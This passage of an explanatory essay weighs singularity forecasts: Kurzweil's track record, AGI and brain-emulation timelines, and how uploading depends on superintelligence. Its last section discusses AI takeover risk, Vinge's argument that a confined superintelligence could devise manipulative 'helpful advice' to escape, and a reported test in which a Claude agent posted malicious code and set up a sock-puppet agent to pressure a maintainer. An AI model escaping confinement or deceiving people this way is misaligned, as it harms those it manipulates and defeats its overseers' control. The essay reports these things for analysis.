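The calculation also requires computing to become a billion times cheaper in about 13 years, so its price would have to halve every five months. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber put the long-term trend at a tenfold fall every five years. At that rate, a billionfold fall would take 45 years and end in the late 2070s. Better software could still bring about a singularity by 2045, but not for the hardware reasons Kurzweil gave.

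### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made more dated forecasts than almost anyone and has graded many of them himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His success rate is 86% if the 12 count as correct.

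Kurzweil's claimed success rate has varied. Earlier in 2010 he had found only 108 predictions in the same book and counted 102 of them (94%) as hits, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He told Fortune (2017) that 86% were correct and 78% correct to the exact year. AI for Good later reported him as saying that 86% were correct to the year.

Independent graders were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group rated only 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse still, with volunteers in 2020 judging about half of 105 statements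 plainly false.

Most of the gap comes from the grading rules, one of which concerns the meaning of words. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He defended this by pointing to certain image sensors and other specialised chips, while citing a forecast that the main 3D technology would have only 6% of the chip market by 2015. He also counted music players and cameras as portable computers, and by that definition most portable computers had no keyboard.

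Kurzweil also treats a prediction that comes true a few years late as essentially correct, because his book made forecasts by decade. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know where technology is going. But Kurzweil says that inventors usually fail because of bad timing, and an investor who expected self-driving cars by 2009 would have lost a lot of money.

The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Graders who split this into two predictions record a miss and a hit, while those who treat it as one record only a miss. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and found that 7% were accurate.

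Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his few failures. That is a fair objection to some critics, including one who listed only eight predictions, but not to Armstrong, whose volunteers graded the whole set. Some volunteers may not have known about products that already existed, which would make the scores they gave too low. Easy predictions, on the other hand, inflate the scores. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting the internet's popularity in 1990, but in 1987 French households were already using nearly three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

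Armstrong's figures are more trustworthy than Kurzweil's because the graders had no stake in the result. The 30% figure is also better than it looks, because most of the statements were specific claims about a world ten years away, and random guesses would have done far worse. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

### The doubters of 2008

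For its 2008 special report, IEEE Spectrum asked prominent technologists whether they expected a singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and recalled the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that futurists had promised in his childhood. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how minds work, thought it might happen, but probably not in the next couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, argued that exponential growth always reaches a limit because it consumes exponentially more resources.

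Doubts about machine dexterity and mind uploading have held up best. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, did not see how machines could match everything evolution had given people, including the use of their fingers. Eighteen years later, language models controlling a simulated robot still could not put laundry into a washing machine. The neurobiologist Steven Rose dismissed claims that people would soon upload their minds as "pretty much crap", and Andrew Schwartz, who works on brain implants, said that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. No one has yet read a memory from a preserved brain.

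Doubts about software have held up worst. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and wrote that no machine came close to passing. AI models now write captions that most people struggle to tell from human ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four abilities that a general AI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought achieving them might take 10 years or 100. Machines have since mastered the language but not the dexterity.

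In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus told IEEE Spectrum that machines might need another 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Less than ten years later, AI was helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so his estimate looks much too long. Hofstadter said in 2023 that language models had overturned his expectations.

No intelligence explosion has taken place, so nothing has yet refuted Pinker or Hawkins. Pinker's examples are weak evidence, because few people wanted to pay for domed cities, whereas companies already spend enormous sums on AI. Hawkins's point about resources is stronger, since better AI has so far required many more chips and much more electricity.

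### Current dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

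Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it holds lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and by 2039 from 25% to about 20%.

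The founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. In November 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects it within two to three years. The difference is partly one of definition, because a system can match an ordinary person's thinking without beating the best professionals in every field. The founders also know about unreleased systems, though they have a commercial interest in optimism.

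The panel's dates may be too late, as the early result of one of its short-range forecasts suggests. METR measures how long the software tasks that AI completes with 80% success would take a human. The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. However, AI is best at software, so progress in other professions could be slower.

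The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss an older AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. However, AI Impacts had told respondents to consider only whether full automation was feasible. The date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year, so few respondents can have had a firm view of it.

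### Where 2064 comes from

The median date of 2064 for human brain emulation comes from Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, not from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, though the model uses the roadmap's estimates of the computing power required. In the model, emulation requires fast enough computers, a project that can afford them, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run draws random values from ranges that Sandberg considered plausible, and emulation arrives when the last requirement is met.

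Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Of the runs that succeeded, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% succeeded before 2040. But in 20% of all runs, computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40%. With an older set of data on computer prices, the median was 2059, but 51% of runs never succeeded.

Sandberg advises taking these results with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. He assumed that scientists can work out how to turn a scan into a working model, and thought the time this would take was the hardest part to estimate. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of successful runs, and neuroscience in 35%. Hardware's larger share now looks wrong, since *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, not hardware, as the main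 obstacle.

The same summary contains a forecast that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall from about $100 in recent projects to about $1 by 2030. Since 1986 the cost has halved about every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 in about 2060. Reaching $1 by 2030 would require the cost to halve every nine months.

The cost of mapping a brain could fall suddenly if AI takes over the proofreading. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate that human proofreading for a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, while imaging would cost only $200–300 million.

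Emulations of smaller animals will provide an earlier test. Scientists cited by the Allen Institute think full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish could take three to eight years. If the fly takes much longer than that, the 2064 date for emulating a human brain will be hard to defend.

### Software, bodies and objects

A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were much more accurate for software than for hardware and biology, which suggests that software forecasts deserve more trust. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon.

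Kurzweil's dates for medicine have slipped furthest. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that death from old age would keep receding. By 2016, according to Luu, he was giving 2029 for this, 18 years later than his original date. His date for a machine passing the Turing test has been 2029 since his bet in 2002.

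The distinction between software and biology has exceptions. Self-driving cars depend mainly on software, yet Kurzweil's predictions about them were off by a decade or more. He was also badly wrong about virtual reality. In the 2020 grading, the five statements that every volunteer called false were all about lifelike virtual or projected experiences, such as a fully convincing sense of touch. DNA sequencing is biology, but its cost fell by about half each year during the Human Genome Project, much as he would have expected.

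Forecasts therefore seem to do best when a technology only has to read, copy or process information, and worst when it has to handle objects in an unpredictable world or change a living body. In genetics, for example, companies already sell predictions of an embryo's intelligence, which require only reading its DNA, but no laboratory is known to have grown a usable human egg from stem cells.

Even forecasts about pure information can be far off. Turing's forecast about machine conversation was more than 20 years too early, and Hanson's about AI was probably much too late. Still, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for the Turing test is much more credible than his forecast of nanobots in the 2030s, because machines already pass shorter versions of the test. The nanobots would require an invention that does not yet exist, followed by years of trials in human brains.

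## Which outcomes depend on which

Kurzweil's nanobots would connect people's brains to AI in the cloud, so they would have little to offer without powerful AI. Many predictions about the singularity depend on one another, though seldom so strictly. Two outcomes, A and B, can be related in five ways:

- A requires B if A cannot happen without B.
- A speeds B if B could happen anyway but will come sooner with A.
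- A removes the need for B if people who have A would have little reason to pursue B.
- A and B share a cause if the same advance brings both closer.
- A blocks B if A makes B impossible or much less likely.

### The six pairs

| Pair | Main relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and enhancement | Conversation speeds enhancement | People direct AI tools in ordinary language, and speech implants use a language model to choose words |
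| Conversation and automation | Full automation requires conversation | Teachers, nurses and salespeople spend much of their day talking |
| Conversation and uploading | Conversation removes part of the need for uploading | A chatbot that imitates a dead person may satisfy the relatives, though it does nothing for the person who died |
| Enhancement and automation | Automation speeds enhancement but removes the economic need for it | Machines could do the research, but employers would not pay extra for clever people if machines did every job better |
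| Enhancement and uploading | They share a cause | Brain implants and brain emulation both need better ways to record neurons |
| Automation and uploading | Automation speeds uploading but removes the economic need for it | Machines could trace neurons and run laboratories, but they would also do the work that uploads might have been paid for |

Automating all labour is the only one of these outcomes that strictly requires another, because a machine that could not hold a conversation could not do every job. The machine would not always have to pass for a human; a machine teacher, for example, only has to make sense to its pupils. Machines already converse well enough for most work that involves conversation, so this requirement no longer delays automation much.

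Some of these dependencies also hold in reverse. More intelligent engineers would build better machines, though embryos selected for intelligence would take decades to become engineers. Copies of uploaded minds could automate all labour without anyone having to design AI, as in Hanson's economy of uploads.

Extreme enhancement could remove the need for uploading as engineers now imagine it, which involves slicing and scanning a brain. In an older interview with WNYC Studios, Kurzweil said that people would become hybrids and that the non-biological part of their intelligence would come to "predominate". If that part did nearly all of someone's thinking, the death of the biological brain might change very little, and what remained would be much like an upload.

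It would also raise the same doubts about survival. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people might end their lives this way without knowing it. Kurzweil replies in the same article that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". That may be true of the species, but it doesn't show that a particular person survives the change. Schneider's warning doesn't apply to a study drug or a chatbot, which leave the brain much as it was.

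None of the four outcomes inherently prevents another. But automation could prevent both enhancement and uploading if people lost control of the machines, the danger Vinge stressed in 1993.

### Rival orders

In Ray Kurzweil's forecast, AI has to come first because people would merge with it. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he expects AGI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when people will think partly in their own brains and partly in the cloud. His reason for adding the cloud is that a skull limits the size of a brain, while the computing power available in the cloud keeps growing.

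Hanson put uploads first because he expected AI to take centuries, and AI's progress has removed that reason.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described several routes to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation and biological enhancement, and thought AI would plausibly get there first. He also warned that research on emulation might lead to AI instead, because scientists who understood how a few brain circuits learn could build an AI on the same principles long before they could copy a particular person's brain. He considered such an AI especially dangerous because its makers might not understand it well.

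AI has since advanced further than emulation, with very little help from brain mapping. Bostrom's warning still matters for anyone who wants to fund emulation as a safer alternative to AI, because the money might speed up AI instead.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects AI to come first. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it to achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and neuroscience that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He thinks some improvement in people's mental abilities is probably possible too. Uploading, he writes, is "almost certainly possible in principle" but faces technical and social obstacles that "likely put it outside the 5-10 year window".

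The window starts when powerful AI arrives, and Amodei gives no date for uploading. But his forecast implies that uploading is very hard. If AI achieves at least 50 years' worth of neuroscience in the window and people still cannot upload, human researchers working alone would have needed more than 50 years from 2024. Unless social obstacles account for most of the delay, that is later than Sandberg's median date of 2064.

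Amodei has since become more guarded about enhancement. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he sees only "a chance" that fast progress in biology will let people raise human intelligence, and fears that the attempt could also make them unstable or power-hungry. He says uploads might someday free humanity from its physical limits but carry risks he finds "disquieting".

Kurzweil and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Kurzweil leaves 16 years between AGI and the full merger, longer than Amodei's window. So far, both have been right that AI would come before large changes to human minds, but the evidence does not yet show how long the gap will be.

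### A survey about digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in February and March 2025 to estimate the chance that the first digital minds would come before AGI, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The question covered only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human.

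Of those who answered, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to come first, and the median probability was 27.5%. The largest group answered at or near zero, while another clustered around 50%.

Part of this result comes from doubt that digital minds will ever exist. The median expert gave a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. Dividing 27.5% by 73% gives a chance of about 38% that digital minds will precede AGI if they are ever created. This figure is rough because medians do not combine exactly, but it makes the order look less settled than the 89% does. Caviola and Saad warn that the answers may reflect confidence in an early AGI more than a belief that digital minds must come after it.

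The experts who expected AGI to come before digital minds argued that companies have stronger reasons to build it, that useful work does not require subjective experience, and that AGI would make digital minds easier to create. A few experts pointed out that AGI, unlike a digital mind, needs a robot body for some jobs, and that having experiences may take less intelligence than doing every job. One worry about all the answers is that people may have kept raising the standard for consciousness as AI systems gradually improved. If today's systems had appeared suddenly ten years ago, many people might have judged them conscious.

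Caviola and Saad also asked experts what kind of system the first digital mind would be. The median expert gave machine-learning systems, such as language models, a 50% chance and brain simulations 15%, with 20% for no digital mind ever. The experts thought brain simulations more likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning. But they thought machine learning more likely to come first because companies already build such systems and spend heavily on them, while large brain simulation projects have missed their goals.

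The sample was not representative. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and most participants had some connection with AI safety, the effective altruism movement or the online forum LessWrong. People in these circles tend to take digital minds seriously, so they probably rated them as more likely, and expected them sooner, than a representative sample would have. The effect on the order is harder to judge, because they also tend to expect AGI early.

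Digital minds and uploads are different. A conscious language model would be a digital mind but not an upload, and if Searle is right, an upload would not be a digital mind. The 27.5% estimate is therefore a poor guide to uploads. Their chance of preceding AGI must be much lower, since the experts assigned most of their probability for the first digital mind to machine learning.

Machine-learning systems could become digital minds without people agreeing that they had. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told Fortune he expects that a large share of researchers will relatively soon regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says in the same article that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer".

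### What superintelligence could not hurry

Superintelligence would speed up only the parts of research that consist of thinking. Amodei lists what would hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, processes too chaotic to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics.

Suppose a new way of recording neurons takes ten rounds of animal experiments, each building on the last. Each round takes six months in the laboratory and eighteen months of planning, fundraising and analysis, so the project takes 20 years. If a superintelligence eliminated those eighteen months, the project would still take five years. A greater intelligence could shorten it further only by reducing the number of rounds or finding a faster experiment. A hundred laboratories working at once would help only with experiments that do not depend on one another's results.

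Amodei thinks many important discoveries are independent in this way, which is why he expects such fast progress. But he is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all of them will work the first time.

Clinical trials would still take time too, though perhaps less than they do now. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and weaker effects do require larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. Methylphenidate's effect of 0.21 would require about 360 people per group, while a drug that raised performance by a full standard deviation would require only 16. But a small trial can miss rare harms, and doctors could not learn a drug's ten-year effects on the brain from a one-year trial,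 however well the drug worked.

Superintelligence would not shorten the time a child selected as an embryo takes to grow up. Adults who changed their own brains would avoid that delay, but they would need surgeons, devices and somewhere to make the devices. Construction would also take time. Robots could work day and night on a chip factory or a hall full of microscopes, but existing factories would first have to build the robots, and concrete would still take weeks to reach its full strength.

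Consent and law also set limits. With foreseeable methods, uploading needs volunteers who accept that the scan will destroy their brains, and doctors who are legally allowed to perform it. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but spread much less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. A superintelligence might persuade people or help legislators write better rules. If it overrode their refusal instead, it would be removing the delay by taking control.

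### Replacing experiments with models

The best reply to these limits is that accurate models could make many experiments unnecessary. Amodei expects AI to develop better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict what a treatment will do in people. Kurzweil goes further, telling Science Friday that researchers would go through "all kinds of diseases using simulated biology".

One was AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring, and then predicted some 200 million. This is an impressive replacement for laboratory work, but it depended on those earlier measurements. Brain researchers have no comparable collection of brains in which they have fully measured both activity and wiring.

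Kurzweil's other example was Moderna's COVID vaccine, which he says the company chose in two days with simulated trials. Moderna did design the vaccine in about two days, but then tested it on some 30,000 people. Amodei puts the time to approval for such vaccines at nine months. A computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those nine months by less than 1%.

The reply is therefore strong for finding promising drugs, weaker for proving them safe, and weakest for uploading. A simulation good enough to replace most experiments on the human brain would already be close to a brain emulation, so researchers could not use it as a shortcut to one. Partial models, such as the one of fly vision, can still help researchers choose which experiments to do.

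### A conditional estimate

Superintelligence would speed up uploading without guaranteeing it, so forecasters need to estimate the chance of uploading separately for futures with and without superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for AI forecasts in general. They point out that a government told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether its decisions could change that chance.

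Choose a date, such as 2070. Let s be the chance that superintelligence exists by then, a the chance of uploading by then if it does, and b the chance of uploading by then if it does not. The overall chance of uploading is

P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

With the invented values s = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, this gives

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

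| Input | Lower value | Chance of uploading | Higher value | Chance of uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, superintelligence arrives (0.6) | 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.9 | 0.455 |
| a, uploading with it (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| b, uploading without it (0.05) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the answer, compared with 0.045 for s and 0.04 for b. People who agree that superintelligence is coming can therefore still disagree widely about uploading. Someone who thinks machines could quickly replace most brain experiments will choose a high a, and someone who expects decades of slow animal work will choose a low one.

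With the original values, 0.30 of the 0.32 chance of uploading comes from futures with superintelligence. If uploading did happen by 2070, there would be a 94% chance that superintelligence existed by then too. The two outcomes therefore tend to occur together or not at all. Someone who treated them as independent would put the chance of both at 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19, instead of 0.30, and the chance of neither at 0.27 instead of 0.38. Forecasters make the same mistake when they multiply the chances of several outcomes after the singularity that share a cause.

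The same formula works for outcomes that hardly depend on superintelligence. Embryo tests are already on sale, so a and b are nearly equal for small genetic gains, and the probability of superintelligence makes almost no difference. For a gain of 50 points among living adults, b is close to zero, so the result depends almost entirely on s and a.

### Who would be in charge

The value of a also includes the chance that somebody will still act on what people want. Full automation does not depend on this, because machines can do all the work for everyone, for a few owners or for purposes of their own. People hope to enhance or upload themselves for their own benefit. Both take laboratories and skilled care, and an upload would also need electricity and legal protection for as long as it ran. People who had lost control of society's resources could not count on any of this.

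Vinge feared such a loss of control. He called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines and using only the results that people had checked. To argue against confinement, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would be like 114 years for the prisoner, which is plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to the prisoner's freedom.

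He did not trust built-in rules either. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would favour more dangerous machines that lacked such rules. The argument about confinement assumes that the machine wants to get out, which a well-designed machine might not. The argument about competition does not depend on that assumption and is harder to answer.

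The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano, who developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks many people might die, and that even if nobody did, it would roughly mean the end of human self-determination.

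*'Sock puppets'* describes a recent example, reported by Field (2026). In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. The incident shows that an agent with a narrow goal can treat people as obstacles, though it does not show that an AI would try to take over the world.

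Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on new algorithms immediately. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If this estimate and the 10% takeover risk describe the same scenario, he expects a machine able to seize power to do so within the year in about three cases out of ten.

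Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to test them against. The expert panel that gave 2050 as its median date for AGI would presumably put the risk over three years much lower, since a takeover would need AI more capable than most of them expect by then. But even if the danger is smaller or comes later than he thinks, it noticeably changes the chance of uploading. Suppose people would have a 0.8 probability of achieving uploading by 2070 if they controlled a superintelligence, and no chance if they lost control of it. The value a = 0.5 then implies a 62.5% chance of keeping control. The overall probability of uploading would fall from 0.32 to 0.26 if that chance were 50%, and rise to 0.45 if it were 90%.

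Setting the chance of enhancement or uploading to zero if humans lose control is a simplification. A machine that cared about people might offer them either one even if they no longer decided anything. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and wrote that he might wish to become one of them. A machine might also scan people's brains for its own purposes, though that would not be the outcome futurists had promised.

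People could also lose control to other people. According to Vinge, Drexler joked that governments with advanced enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Amodei makes the point seriously, arguing that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the whole population, and that full automation would remove the leverage this gives people. A small group that owned the machines could then keep enhancement and uploading for itself.

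Enhanced people might be better able to supervise superintelligent machines, so enhancement could help prevent a loss of control that might otherwise end it. Field quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. But if Christiano's three-year estimate is right, a child selected as an embryo in December 2026 would be only about two years old when that period ends. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. He thinks no single method available today has a better than even chance of controlling it.
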